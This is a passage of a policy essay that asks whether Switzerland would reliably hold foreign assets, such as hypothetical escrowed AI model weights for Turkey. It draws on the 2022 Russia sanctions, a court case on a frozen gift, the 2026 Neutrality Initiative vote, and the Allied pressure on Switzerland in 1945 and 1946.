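The amendment does not change Switzerland's duties under international law. EDA's *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (2026) explains that the old Act was stricter than the law of neutrality. It barred exports to countries in a civil war, although the law of neutrality does not apply to civil wars. It also barred exports of goods that had no bearing on the fighting, such as equipment for ground troops in a war fought only at sea. Article 18 of the new text, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), still lets the Federal Council make a buyer promise not to re-export if foreign, neutrality or security policy requires it. SP Schweiz expected the government to use this clause to keep refusing re-exports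 to Ukraine. If it does, little will change for Ukraine, though the refusal will depend more on the government's judgment than before.

### Solidarity with partners

The government also presents cooperation with like-minded states as part of what neutrality is for. The FDFA's fact sheet on sanctions says that adopting them upholds international law and expresses solidarity with Switzerland's most important partners in foreign, security and economic policy. In 2022, the FDFA ruled out joining NATO because members must defend one another, but said that closer forms of cooperation "can and should be examined". It also said that exceptions for arms to democratic states could be debated politically, but warned that a breach of the law of neutrality would damage Swiss credibility.

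The Federal Council (2022) saw no need for a new neutrality doctrine to accommodate the sanctions. After a discussion on 7 September 2022, it declared that the 1993 policy was still valid and left enough room for manoeuvre.

Solidarity as a reason for sanctions is worrying to anyone who wants a neutral custodian. A country can avoid giving Switzerland the reason it had in 2022 by not invading its neighbours, but it cannot so easily avoid falling out with Switzerland's partners. In the escrow example, Turkey fears a dispute with the EU, and a host that values solidarity with the EU has a reason to take the EU's side.

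### Ownership and the profits on the reserves

The government's case is most reassuring on confiscation. In August 2026 a SECO spokesman, Fabian Maienfisch, told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that Switzerland had no legal basis to seize the assets of Russia's central bank or assets that private Russian companies had acquired lawfully, according to Infox's *Швейцария заявила об отсутствии оснований для изъятия российских активов* (2026). Russian media reported the remark, but it is consistent with what Switzerland has done since 2022.

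Switzerland also declined to follow the EU in spending the profits from the immobilised reserves on Ukraine. In 2024 EU governments agreed to do this and paid out a first 1.5 billion euros, mostly for defence. According to Swissinfo's *EU releases €1.5B frozen assets to Ukraine*, SECO said that Swiss law and the country's international obligations prevented it from generating "any extraordinary income" from the Russian central bank's funds.

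This wording leaves unclear whether the law forbids Switzerland to take such profits or whether there are none to take. SECO had earlier given a practical reason when Belgium promised Ukraine 1.7 billion euros from its tax on the interest. It said that the freeze in Switzerland "does not lead to substantial profits", as Swissinfo's *Frozen Russian assets are not very profitable, say Swiss authorities* reports. Euroclear in Belgium holds about 185 billion euros of the reserves, more than twenty times the Swiss amount. Switzerland therefore gave up little by refusing, so its restraint is weaker evidence than it would be if billions had been at stake.

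The Swiss government has also not ruled out joining a wider scheme to use frozen Russian assets. The European Commission later proposed a loan to Ukraine backed by up to 210 billion euros of frozen Russian funds, but EU leaders failed to agree on it. SECO commented in Swissinfo's *Switzerland keeps tabs on EU's Russian funds debate* that any internationally agreed approach must respect the rule of law and international law and preserve financial stability. A carefully drafted scheme might meet these conditions. Swiss law currently provides no legal basis for such a step, but parliament can change that. Still, Switzerland has so far given Ukraine neither the Russian reserves it holds nor the income on them, whereas the EU has sent Ukraine income from the reserves held there.

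### Contesting a freeze in court

Owners can challenge a freeze by asking SECO to release the asset. If SECO refuses, they can appeal to the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) and then to the Federal Supreme Court. The Federal Administrative Court's judgment *B-3805/2025* (2026) illustrates this procedure.

On 2 March 2022, two days after Switzerland adopted the sanctions, a Russian billionaire transferred 60 million dollars to a half-brother's account at the same bank, with the payment reference "GIFT TO BROTHER". The EU listed the billionaire on 15 March and Switzerland followed a day later. The half-brother was never on the Swiss list, but the bank blocked the money and reported it to SECO in April.

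Since the ordinance also freezes assets that a listed person controls indirectly, the case depended on who could decide what happened to the money. SECO must prove control, but because evidence abroad is hard to get, it need only show that control is so probable that no other explanation merits serious consideration. The owner must then raise substantial doubts. SECO looks at how close the listed person and the recipient are, how independent the recipient is, how the gift compares with earlier ones and what the two agreed in writing.

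The half-brother produced a contract stating that the gift came "without any restrictions and terms", and pointed to an earlier gift of 67 million dollars in 2017. He said the money was to cover a shortage of cash after Russian shares collapsed while he still owed an auction house for a painting. The court did not believe this, because he had turned down a bridging loan and had bought several expensive watches in the following months. The billionaire had also moved 280 million dollars, including the 60 million, to three close relatives in about three weeks. The court held that unconditional wording is typical of transfers meant to evade sanctions, and found it highly probable that the billionaire still controlled the money.

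The result seems right on these facts. The half-brother could still appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The procedure is more troubling, because an owner with a good case would have gone through it too. SECO took two years and ten months to decide on the request for release, and admitted that since late 2022 it had lacked the staff to handle such work promptly. The court called the delay long and at the upper limit of what was tolerable, but found no violation. The court itself took another eight months to rule, and by then the money had been blocked for almost four years. The half-brother also had to pay 50,000 francs in court costs.

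A bank needs much less evidence to start a freeze than SECO needs to defend one. *Sanctions 2026* (Reich, Projer and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 judgment in which the same court confirmed that a bank reporting frozen assets has to show only a certain plausibility. An owner can therefore lose access to the assets on a plausible suspicion and wait years for the authorities to test it properly.

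The judges also defer to the government on policy. They will examine whether a listed person controls an account, but they are reluctant to review whether a freeze is necessary, because sanctions protect Swiss interests and have serious political effects. A foreign owner can therefore win by showing that the bank or SECO got the facts wrong, but is unlikely to persuade a court that Switzerland should not have joined the sanctions.

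### Title without use

The half-brother argued that the freeze violated the constitutional guarantee of property. The court answered that a freeze leaves ownership "formally" intact and that the ordinance allows exceptions, particularly for hardship.

This is a fair answer to an owner who wants the money back eventually. But the assets may be worth less by then, because the owner cannot sell a frozen security while its price falls.

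It is a poor answer to an owner who chose a custodian in order to have something available in an emergency. As a compromise, the half-brother had offered to use the money and account for it to SECO every month. SECO replied that it allows such supervised arrangements only for companies, where weighty public interests are at stake, such as keeping a Swiss firm in business. The court agreed. It said that a freeze is meant to prevent all use of the money, so supervised use would be an exception to the freeze rather than a milder form of it.

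By the same reasoning, if a Swiss freeze covered the weights in the escrow example, Turkey could not expect to get them by offering to let inspectors watch how it used the model. An appeal as slow as the half-brother's could outlast the model's useful life.

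## The case for strict neutrality and the 2026 vote that rejected it

Supporters of strict neutrality want Switzerland to treat both sides in a war alike, economically as well as militarily. Their proposal, the Neutrality Initiative, would have written this into the constitution and taken the decision on most wartime sanctions away from the government. On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters rejected it. Of the positions in the Swiss debate, strict neutrality comes closest to what a foreign depositor would want, but the initiative's text had gaps that would have left many depositors exposed.

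### The argument for a fixed rule

On the strict view, neutrality protects a country because other states know in advance what it will do. A government planning a war has no reason to attack a neighbour that will certainly stay out of it, and no reason to move its money out of that neighbour's banks. It makes both judgments before the war begins, so neither side can count on a neutral state that waits until the fighting starts and then decides on the merits whether to stay out.

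The Swiss record gives this argument some support. Under the same statute and doctrine, Switzerland declined to freeze Russian assets in 2014 but froze them in 2022. The government explains the difference by the gravity of the invasion. That may be a good reason, but a Russian with an account in Zurich in 2015 could not have known how grave an act had to be to trigger a freeze.

Strict neutralists also hold that a state that sanctions one belligerent has taken a side. The EU imposed its sanctions to weaken Russia in the war, and by copying them Switzerland added its banks to the effort. This is what Christoph Blocher meant by calling Switzerland a party to the war. His claim is hard to defend in law, since the Hague rules on equal treatment cover only war goods. But strict neutralists are mainly concerned with how other states will react, and those states are free to treat sanctions as taking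 sides even if the Hague rules don't prohibit them.

The standard objection to strict neutrality, which the Swiss government has made since 1990, is that standing aside helps the lawbreaker. Strict neutralists can answer that every policy helps somebody, and that a fixed rule at least lets each side foresee the effects. A fixed rule also spares the Swiss government from judging who started a war, which was easy for Ukraine but is much harder in other cases. These are good reasons for a depositor to prefer strict neutrality, but they do little to answer the objection of a country under invasion.

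Switzerland's lapses between 1938 and 1990, including its freeze on German assets, showed that strict neutrality works less well in practice than in theory. A constitutional rule might have been followed more closely than a policy that ministers could make exceptions to, but Switzerland has never tried one.

### Who holds the view

Blocher, the most influential figure in the right-wing SVP, initiated the proposal in 2022 in response to the sanctions, according to SonntagsZeitung (2026). The association Pro Suisse launched it with leading SVP members. The campaign argued on its website that Switzerland was "abandoning its neutrality, piece by piece", through the EU sanctions and closer ties with NATO. Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026) also reports that supporters complained the country had moved too close to both organisations.

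They particularly criticized Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis, who in 2022 introduced the term "cooperative neutrality" for a policy of working selectively with the EU and NATO on security while staying out of alliances. Volt Switzerland notes in its briefing that critics such as the neutrality scholar Pascal Lottaz regard the concept as a political repackaging of neutrality with no separate legal meaning.

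The SVP was not entirely united. SonntagsZeitung found some members who expected to lose and others who thought the text went too far, though hardly anyone would say so in public. Hannes Germann, a member of the upper house, was one of the few who openly disagreed with Blocher, at least a little.

Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports that part of the left also backed the initiative. In LeeWas' *20 Minuten-/Tamedia-Abstimmungsumfrage* (2026), an online poll of about 13,000 people in August, only 7 per cent of Social Democratic supporters and 15 per cent of Green supporters intended to vote yes, compared with 82 per cent of SVP supporters.

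LeeWas also asked those in favour which argument they found most convincing:

- 38 per cent chose the argument that a rule in the constitution would stop the government and politicians from watering neutrality down and interpreting it as they pleased.
- 29 per cent chose the argument that Switzerland can mediate credibly only if the parties to a conflict see it as impartial.
- 21 per cent chose the argument that staying out of sanctions would keep Switzerland from becoming a party to a war and losing its independence.
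- 8 per cent chose the argument that the initiative would keep Switzerland out of military alliances such as NATO.

The most popular reason among supporters was distrust of ministers' discretion, a distrust that a foreign depositor would share. Supporters who chose this reason cared more about taking the decision away from ministers than about what ministers had decided in 2022.

### Russia's endorsement and the argument from mediation

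*Swiss vote down neutrality measures* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Kremlin publicly endorsed the initiative. The endorsement is weak evidence for the strict view. Russia may sincerely think that a neutral state should not impose sanctions, but it would also have gained directly from a yes vote, which would have removed the basis for Swiss sanctions against it. The endorsement also doesn't show whether Russians would have trusted Swiss banks again if the initiative had passed.

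Moscow's support probably hurt the initiative at home. One party announced its position under the slogan "No to the pro-Putin initiative" (easyvote, *Abstimmungsparolen der Parteien*, 2026). Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* lists doubts about the backers' motives among the causes of the defeat.

Warring parties choose a host for peace talks because it is useful to them, and a neutrality clause in the host's constitution does little to change that. Volt cites, in the initiative's favour, an older scholarly view that impartiality makes a country acceptable as a host, but it also gives several counterexamples. Egypt and Israel negotiated at Camp David in 1978, and the parties to the Bosnian war at Dayton in 1995, both in the United States, which nobody considered neutral. Turkey, which Volt also lists as a mediator, belongs to NATO.

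Switzerland's success or failure as a mediator is a poor guide to whether it would be a reliable custodian. A delegation can leave immediately if it loses confidence in its host, but a depositor has to choose the host years before a crisis and cannot take the asset back once a freeze begins. Russia could therefore accept Geneva as a place to talk and still refuse to leave anything valuable there.

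### What the initiative would have changed

The initiative would have added one article to the constitution, with four clauses.

The first clause declared Switzerland neutral and its neutrality "perpetual and armed", which matched existing practice. The constitution already requires the government and parliament to safeguard neutrality, but lets them decide what that involves.

The second clause would have barred Switzerland from joining a military alliance, which it has no plans to do. It would also have imposed a new ban on cooperating with alliances, except if someone attacked Switzerland or was preparing to. Volt expected this ban to end most of the work Switzerland now does with NATO, including cyber defence, joint training and peacekeeping in Kosovo. Opponents pointed out that armies cannot build up cooperation in the few weeks between the first signs of an attack and the attack itself.

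The third clause, on sanctions, would have barred Switzerland from taking part in wars between other states, as is already the case, and from adopting "non-military coercive measures against belligerent states". It made exceptions for Switzerland's obligations to the United Nations and for measures to stop people from evading other countries' sanctions. Under this text, Switzerland could not have adopted the EU's sanctions in 2022. If it had passed in 2026, the government would presumably have had to lift the freeze on private Russian assets or replace it with rules against evasion like those of 2014.

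The fourth clause would have required Switzerland to use its neutrality to prevent and resolve conflicts and to offer itself as a mediator, which it already does.

### Parliament and the failed counter-proposal

Pro Suisse submitted 129,806 valid signatures on 11 April 2024, above the 100,000 required for an initiative. The Federal Council recommended rejecting the initiative and offered no alternative text.

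In June 2025 the Senate, the upper house, rejected the initiative but adopted a compromise counter-proposal that would have put permanent and armed neutrality into the constitution without restricting sanctions. The Swiss Parliament's *Wahrung der schweizerischen Neutralität (Neutralitätsinitiative)* (2025) records the senators' 19 June vote on whether to take up the counter-proposal. It would not have helped a foreign depositor, because the government would have kept its existing discretion over sanctions.

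The lower house debated the initiative and the counter-proposal for about eight hours in early March 2026, as Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects neutrality initiative* reports. It rejected the initiative by 128 votes to 60, and only the SVP wanted to recommend a yes. It then rejected the counter-proposal by 109 to 77, although the SVP and members of the Centre and Green Liberal groups supported it. The Senate voted on the counter-proposal again on 12 March, but the proposal never reached the ballot. Voters therefore had to choose between the strict text and the existing constitution.

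The SVP holds two of the seven seats in the Federal Council. By convention, ministers publicly support the government's decisions even if they voted against them in private, so the SVP's ministers could not campaign for stricter neutrality. Bloomberg's *Swiss Voters Set to Reject Stricter Neutrality, Early Poll Shows* (2026) notes that the party has often avoided this constraint by taking its causes directly to the voters.

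### The campaign and the result

An initiative needs a majority of both voters and cantons to pass. This one was behind in every poll and fell further behind as the vote approached. The table gives the percentages for and against.

| Date (2026) | Source | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | LeeWas | 34 | 54 |
| 3–16 August | gfs.bern | 42 | 54 |
| 12–13 August | LeeWas | 36 | 62 |
| Mid-September | Last poll, reported by Meier | – | about 67 |
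| 27 September | Official result | 29.85 | 70.15 |

The two August polls differed by more than their margins of error. gfs.bern's *1. SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 27 September 2026* (2026), a poll for the public broadcaster, put the yes side six points higher than LeeWas did and was further from the result. It also found that 73 per cent of those planning to vote had made up their minds. Party loyalty and trust in the government had the most influence on their choice. By mid-September, two-thirds were against, according to Meier's *Letzte Umfrage* (2026).

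Every canton voted no, including Italian-speaking Ticino, and turnout was around 47 per cent, about the long-term average. Polls had shown somewhat more support among rural voters and in Italian-speaking Switzerland. LeeWas had found a narrow majority in favour among Italian speakers, but its sample there was small, with a margin of error of 18 points.

The defeat was too large for the SVP's opponents to have produced it alone. Reporting on a post-vote survey, Fehlmann (2026) writes in *Blocher mochte nicht einmal seine eigenen Reihen überzeugen* that quite a few of the party's own supporters had turned away from Blocher's idea.

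### Why voters said no

The most detailed evidence on voters' reasons comes from before the vote. LeeWas asked opponents of the initiative, as well as supporters, which argument convinced them most. Thirty-one per cent of opponents said the initiative would severely limit Switzerland's ability to act and to respond flexibly to events abroad. Another 27 per cent said that refusing to sanction breaches of international law would look like siding with aggressors and damage the country's reputation. Twenty-six per cent were most worried about defence cooperation, and only 11 per cent chose the risk that trading partners such as the EU would retaliate against the Swiss economy.

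Most opponents chose an argument about what Switzerland ought to be free to do, or about how its conduct would look, rather than fear of retaliation. If that fear had been the main motive, the result would have shown mostly that Switzerland gives way to pressure. But people do not always give pollsters their real motives, and a voter may find it more comfortable to cite reputation than money.

Volt cites polling in which 71 per cent considered the sanctions on Russia right and 64 per cent considered them compatible with neutrality. In *Sicherheit 2026*, an annual ETH Zurich survey that Volt summarises, only 54 per cent believed that neutrality protects Switzerland from international conflicts, the lowest share so far. The SVP campaigned on the slogan that neutrality "is useful and protects", but Journal21's *Das Volk sieht es nicht so eng wie die SVP* (2026) concluded from the ETH survey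 that many people were not convinced that neutrality protects them from war.

The Swiss still overwhelmingly want to keep neutrality, though the share in favour fell from 97 per cent in early 2022 to 89 per cent after the invasion and 85 per cent in January 2026. *Einstellungen zur Neutralität und zur NATO in Österreich und der Schweiz* (Ferst, Szvircsev Tresch and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that neutrality remains a stable value in Austria and Switzerland, while people adjust what they mean by it. The surveys support Cassis's statement after the result that it was "not a vote against neutrality".

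### Whether the clause would have made custody safe

If voters had approved strict neutrality and Turkey were considering the Geneva escrow arrangement, the new article would have helped Turkey less than either campaign implied.

The ban would have covered only sanctions against states at war. If the EU had imposed sanctions on Turkey over gas drilling or the arrest of opposition politicians while Turkey was at peace, Switzerland could still have joined them under the Embargo Act. A depositor in Geneva would therefore have been better protected from Swiss sanctions when its country was at war than when it was in a peacetime dispute.

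The exception for UN sanctions would have mattered in a war, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such sanctions. Volt's briefing argues against the initiative on the grounds that it would have handed control over Swiss sanctions to a body in which Russia and China have a veto. As depositors, the five permanent members could have been certain that no UN sanctions would ever reach their assets in Switzerland. Any other state would have needed one of the five to protect it, or a Council too divided to act.

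Turkey might well have found such a protector. The Council rarely agrees on sanctions in a war that divides the great powers, so the clause would often have worked for smaller states too. But Turkey would have depended on the goodwill of Washington, Moscow or Beijing, and it would have gone to Geneva to avoid depending on a foreign power. The United States and China would have had the firmest guarantee, but they have large AI industries of their own and little need of a Swiss custodian.

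The exception for evasion is even more awkward for escrow, because releasing a model could itself look like evasion. If Turkey were at war and the EU banned the supply of advanced AI models to it, the French company could no longer provide its service. That would meet the condition for release, and the custodian in Geneva would hand over a copy of the same model. The EU would see this as plain evasion through Switzerland. The Swiss government could have blocked the transfer under the new article without adopting any sanctions itself.

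In 2014, such rules stopped new business but left existing accounts alone. A government following that precedent might have let an old escrow contract continue to its end, or it might equally have treated the handover as new business. Volt notes that the exception left legal questions open and that enforcing it well would have been a "Herculean task". The initiative's supporters wanted above all to end interpretation by ministers, but ministers would have had to interpret the text extensively to apply it here.

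A later vote could also have repealed the article, but a depositor would have had time to respond. The initiative itself took almost two and a half years to get from the submission of signatures to the ballot, and parliament would have needed at least months to put a repeal to the voters. The 2022 freeze came within four days of the invasion. With months of notice, Turkey could have moved its copy of the weights to another country, if the contract allowed it. This notice is the best argument for a constitutional rule. Swiss policy could still have changed, but only through a public process with a known date.

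The article would therefore have given strong protection to a permanent member of the Security Council with money in a Swiss bank, such as Russia in 2022. It would have protected a middle-sized country with a claim to AI weights only if there was a war, the Security Council stayed divided, and the Swiss government did not regard releasing the weights as evasion.

### What a depositor can learn from the result

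The vote gave the government's discretion over sanctions a popular mandate in addition to its basis in statute. Swissinfo interprets the result as approval of the kind of neutrality Switzerland has practised since the invasion. For now, a foreign owner can no longer hope that the government went further in 2022 than the public wanted and that voters will restrain it.

The vote gave the government a limited mandate, since turnout was 47 per cent and only about a third of eligible voters cast a no. They endorsed the government's freedom to decide each time whether to follow the EU, so a government that declined to join some future EU sanctions could also cite the vote. In the ETH survey, only half of respondents wanted Switzerland to take a clear side in non-military foreign conflicts, a record low, while 30 per cent wanted it to do so in military ones, the highest share in 26 years.

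In 2022 ministers had to worry that the public would see freezing Russian accounts as a betrayal of neutrality. In 2026 a campaign that made exactly that charge, backed by the country's largest party, won under 30 per cent of the vote and no canton. If the EU asked Switzerland to block the release of weights to Turkey, the Federal Council would have less to fear from voters than it did in 2022.

A custody arrangement might have to last for decades, during which opinion could shift again. In the August LeeWas poll, 45 per cent of people under 35 supported the initiative, compared with 26 per cent of those aged 65 and over. If today's younger voters keep their views as they age, a second attempt at a strict rule could come much closer to passing than the first.

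## The case that a small neutral cannot hold out against its neighbours

A strict rule in the constitution would bind Swiss ministers, but neighbouring countries could still make it hard to keep. Sceptics of neutral custody argue that a small state will block a foreigner's assets whenever its neighbours want this badly enough, whatever it has promised. Events in 1945 largely support this view. The 2022 decision is harder to interpret, because foreign governments, most Swiss parties and much of the Swiss public all wanted sanctions.

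### The choice facing the host

Suppose a host state has promised to let a custodian release an asset on agreed conditions, and its neighbours then ask it to block the release. On the sceptical view, it keeps its promise only while

R + T > S

where

- R is the future custody business it would lose by breaking the promise;
- T is any penalty that a treaty imposes for the breach;
- S is the cost its neighbours can inflict if it refuses to join them.

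Switzerland trades far more with the EU than with Russia. Its goods trade with the EU is about 250 billion francs a year. Its trade with Russia came to 4.7 billion in 2021, according to the business federation economiesuisse, and Russia ranked 23rd among its trading partners in goods. Russian clients also held less than a tenth of the more than two trillion francs that foreigners keep with Swiss banks, on the bankers' own estimate of 150 to 200 billion. Wealthy Russians relied on Switzerland far more than it relied on them, since press reports cited by Petrig put about 30 per cent of the foreign assets of Russian people and companies in Swiss accounts.

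Custody of AI weights would start as a much smaller business than banking. Suppose, using invented figures, that Swiss custodians earned 50 million francs a year from it and expected to do so for twenty years. R would then be at most a billion francs. If the EU answered a Swiss refusal with measures that cost Swiss firms one per cent of the value of their EU trade, S would be about 2.5 billion in the first year alone. A treaty would have to supply the missing 1.5 billion, and Turkey would need a way to collect it.

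S is not fixed either, and it can rise just when R and T tend to fall, so the promise is weakest when the beneficiary needs it. Normally, the EU would not spend much effort on encrypted files in Geneva. Once it has fallen out with Turkey and cut off its AI service, the files are a gap in the EU's measures, and closing it may be worth a quarrel with Switzerland. R tends to fall because other depositors may regard the sanctioned country as a special case and leave their assets where they are, so the host loses less business. T tends to fall because a country under sanctions has fewer means of enforcing a treaty penalty.

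Much of the pressure on Switzerland would come through its banks. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that states with authority over the hubs of a network, such as the dollar payment system, can watch what passes through them and shut others out. Switzerland is a large financial centre but does not control those hubs. Volt warned in its campaign briefing that if Switzerland became known as a place to evade sanctions, it could face EU countermeasures and American secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned party.

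Such leverage can work without the Swiss government because large banks follow foreign sanctions anyway, and so do insurers and commodity firms, according to SIF, the state secretariat for international finance. A custodian that needs a dollar account might refuse to release the weights even if Swiss law allowed it.

Research on credible commitment suggests a partial remedy. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the English Crown could borrow far more after 1688 because Parliament could now stop it from rewriting the terms of its debts. A constitutional rule could similarly hold Swiss ministers to a custody promise, but the EU could still raise S until the voters themselves decided that the promise was not worth keeping.

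### The freeze of February 1945

By early 1945 Switzerland depended on the Allies for essential supplies. Germany had supplied much of Switzerland's coal and iron, but had been unable to deliver any coal since late November. Swiss food reserves would barely last until the next harvest, and stocks in Spain and Portugal had been out of reach for five months. Supplies had to cross France, which the Allies had liberated.

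The foreign ministry wrote in an internal report that Switzerland had its back to the wall and had to get transit through France moving again at any price. Dodis, the research centre for Swiss diplomatic documents, later published the report as *Rapport du Département politique sur les négociations financières avec la Délégation alliée* (1992).

American, British and French delegations opened talks in Bern on 12 February. The Allies feared that leading Nazis would hide money in neutral countries to rebuild their power after the war. Lauchlin Currie, an assistant to President Roosevelt who led the American team, told the Swiss that effective action against such assets was "a sine qua non of the trade agreement under discussion". On 16 February, four days after the talks opened, the Federal Council froze German assets in Switzerland, including those of Germans who lived there. The government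 also took four days to adopt sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

Until then the banks had prevented even a general survey of foreign deposits, arguing that it would fatally damage the country's reputation for discretion and that foreign capital would leave at the first opportunity. This argument about R had prevailed while the Allies had little to offer or withhold. Frei (1969), in *Das Washingtoner Abkommen von 1946*, found that the Allies treated neutrals increasingly firmly as German power crumbled.

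The foreign ministry's report concludes that Switzerland would have had to take all these measures sooner or later in its own interest. There is some evidence for this. Officials had accepted the idea of a limited survey shortly before the Allies arrived, and they had drafted a ban on trade in foreign banknotes in February 1944. But they did not issue the ban until 2 March 1945, when the Allied delegations were still in Bern.

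A sudden conviction about German conduct does not explain why Switzerland froze German assets when it did. It had begun freezing the assets of German-occupied countries in 1940, partly to protect their owners, but waited almost five years to freeze Germany's. By then Germany could no longer deliver coal, and the Allies held the route through France.

Even so, the Swiss held out on some points. They refused to bind themselves to whatever controls the Allies might adopt later. They agreed to survey German assets, but "for their own purposes" and without promising to collect the owners' names. They also kept the right to buy some German gold, for uses such as the costs of German diplomats and payments to the Red Cross.

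The Swiss then applied the agreement loosely. In May 1945 the American legation reported that Switzerland had since bought 3,000 kilograms of German gold for purposes the agreement excluded, according to an American government history, *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*. By autumn the American minister in Bern was complaining about slow progress on the survey.

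### The Washington Agreement of 1946

The freeze left open who would get the German assets. The Allies claimed them for reparations, and the United States still had Swiss assets frozen in America. US Treasury officials called control of the Swiss assets "the most potent weapon we have" for obtaining Swiss compliance.

When negotiations moved to Washington in the spring of 1946, the Americans told the Swiss delegation that it might as well go home if it did not change its mind. Dodis' *The Washington Agreement of 1946* (2016) recounts that the delegation's leader, Walter Stucki, called this scandalous insolence but reported to Bern that the Allies could make Swiss lives quite miserable.

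The two sides agreed on 25 May that Switzerland would liquidate the German assets, give half the proceeds to the Allies and keep the rest against its own claims on Germany. Switzerland would also hand over gold worth 250 million francs, or 58 million dollars, because its central bank had bought gold that Germany had looted. In return it got its American assets back and an end to the Allied blacklists of firms that had traded with Germany.

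Accounts differ on how badly the Swiss did. Dodis considers the gold payment only slightly smaller than the demand that the Swiss had called impossible to meet. The American account rates the payment much lower. The Allies had asked for 130 million dollars in gold in April, the estimated value of the looted Belgian gold alone, and their estimates of all the looted gold in Switzerland began at 200 million.

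The Swiss got these terms because the Allies did not use all their power. The US Treasury wanted to threaten economic sanctions, but Secretary of State James Byrnes rejected this, and Britain and France were eager to resume trade, according to the Florida Center for Instructional Technology's *Postwar Allied-Swiss Negotiations*, a reprint of American government findings. The history of the Allied efforts adds that Swiss resistance stiffened in 1945 when the Allies disagreed. S is therefore smaller than the harm neighbours could do in theory, because sanctions hurt the countries that impose them and one reluctant ally can weaken the rest.

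Switzerland paid the gold promptly but delayed the rest for six years while it argued about exchange rates and insisted on compensation for the German owners. In 1952 the Allies accepted a lump sum of 121.5 million francs, or 28 million dollars, which West Germany agreed to reimburse to Switzerland. The Allied half would have been 125 million dollars even on the low Swiss estimate of the assets in 1946.

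In 1945 Switzerland agreed within four days to freeze German assets, but it resisted transferring their ownership for seven years. That resistance helped Germans with money in Zurich. Similar resistance would do little for Turkey, because its escrowed model would be obsolete long before seven years had passed. Switzerland's neighbours would need only a freeze, which was easier to get than a transfer.

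### What others asked of Switzerland in February 2022

Foreign governments made requests in the four days between the invasion of Ukraine and the Swiss decision, but no ultimatum appears in the published accounts. In addition to the EU ambassador's appeal, Wendy Sherman called the Swiss foreign ministry on 25 February. According to the US State Department's *Deputy Secretary Sherman's Call with Swiss State Secretary Leu* (2022), Sherman and Leu condemned the invasion and promised to keep coordinating to hold Russia accountable. Such summaries are written for the public and would be unlikely to include a private warning.

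Some pressure came through the press. *Wie sieht die Neutralität der Zukunft aus?* (Poletti, 2022) reports that the German paper Bild am Sonntag accused Switzerland of using neutrality as a pretext for business with despots and oligarchs. Thomas Cottier, a Swiss professor of economic law, warned that staying out of the sanctions would look like a fig leaf for commercial interests and would burden coming negotiations with the EU. Ministers could take this prediction seriously without a threat from any EU official.

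The demands inside Switzerland were more specific and came with a deadline. On Friday 25 February a committee of the lower house proposed a declaration urging the government to join the EU's sanctions. It argued that a country where Russian companies trade commodities and obtain financial services had to accept the responsibility that came with this business. Parliament was due to convene on Monday afternoon, and NZZ (2022), a Zurich newspaper, expected the declaration to pass. The Federal Council called its own meeting for 11.30 that morning, in time to act before the vote.

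Protesters in several cities were demanding tougher sanctions. In a poll published that Sunday, 52 per cent wanted Switzerland to join the EU and American sanctions, 24 per cent were against and the rest were undecided. Anger at home is a separate pressure on a state that keeps a promise to an unpopular depositor. The sceptic's inequality leaves it out, because S covers only what neighbours can inflict.

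The Swiss government had little reason not to adopt the sanctions. The law of neutrality does not forbid freezing assets. The possible loss of future business looked more serious. NBC Washington reported that a Swiss embassy report from Moscow had called Switzerland "by far the most important destination worldwide" for managing rich Russians' wealth, with net transfers of 2.5 billion dollars in 2020. But the government saw no threat to the financial centre, according to finews.asia's *Switzerland Adopts EU Sanctions*. The business federation economiesuisse expected only small immediate effects and supported the sanctions.

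### Pressure or conviction

The inequality predicts a freeze in 2022, but so does the government's own explanation that the invasion convinced it. The Washington Times (2022) quoted Foreign Minister Cassis as saying that the attack was unacceptable under international law, politically and morally. Shields and Koltrowitz (2022), in *Switzerland joins EU sanctions against Russia despite neutral status since 1815*, also quote him as saying "of course we stand on the side of Western values". A government that had given in to pressure would probably have said much the same, so these statements do little to show which explanation is right.

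The timing suggests that conviction was not the only reason Switzerland adopted the sanctions. Ministers knew on Thursday that Russia had invaded, but on Friday they still chose only to prevent sanctions evasion. By Monday, the biggest change was in the reaction at home and abroad. Some of the delay has innocent explanations. The economics minister forgot to submit the formal proposal, and SIF points out that Switzerland cannot adapt its law until the final EU texts are available. The EU adopted its second package only on Friday. But the government could have announced its intention before the texts were ready.

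The government probably did not share a single conviction either. According to NZZ, Finance Minister Ueli Maurer of the SVP spoke on television that Thursday of a humiliated "Russian soul" and wanted Switzerland to help calm the conflict. Justice Minister Karin Keller-Sutter indicated on Sunday that she favoured tougher measures. Maurer and the other SVP minister ran the departments with most responsibility for sanctions.

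The entry bans of 28 February, which the government based on its own constitutional powers, suggest that it acted out of conviction rather than just to relieve pressure. Copying the EU's list would probably have satisfied the government's critics, so it had little reason to add the bans if it only wanted the pressure to stop.

Switzerland's refusal to join the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2014 fits both explanations, conviction about aggression and fear of the EU, because Russia's breach and the pressure on Switzerland were both smaller then. A better test would be EU sanctions on a country that had attacked nobody and whose business Switzerland valued. Fear of the EU would give the government a reason to join them, but conviction about aggression would not. The sanctions on Zimbabwe do not provide this test, because Switzerland had little at stake there.

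Government papers could also help. Historians know how much coal and transit mattered in 1945 because officials wrote it down for their colleagues. Swiss archives normally open such files after thirty years, so those from February 2022 should become available in the 2050s. The sceptics' case would be stronger if the minutes show ministers discussing EU market access or American penalties. If ministers talked mainly about parliament and the polls, the sceptics would have to add domestic opinion to their model.

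On the present evidence, that second outcome looks more likely. The invasion shocked Swiss voters and parties, and they pushed a divided government into a decision that Switzerland's neighbours also wanted. The decision reflected real conviction, much of it from the public. Ammann records a poll published in late March in which 50 per cent of respondents considered the sanctions appropriate and another 34 per cent wanted harsher ones.

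This reading is somewhat better for Turkey than the sceptics' account. If a freeze requires a shocked Swiss public, a dispute over gas drilling might not be enough to trigger one. But ministers weigh more than principle. The foreign ministry (EDA) lists economic relations with other countries among the criteria for adopting sanctions, along with foreign policy and law. And in 1945, outside pressure was enough without a comparable public campaign.

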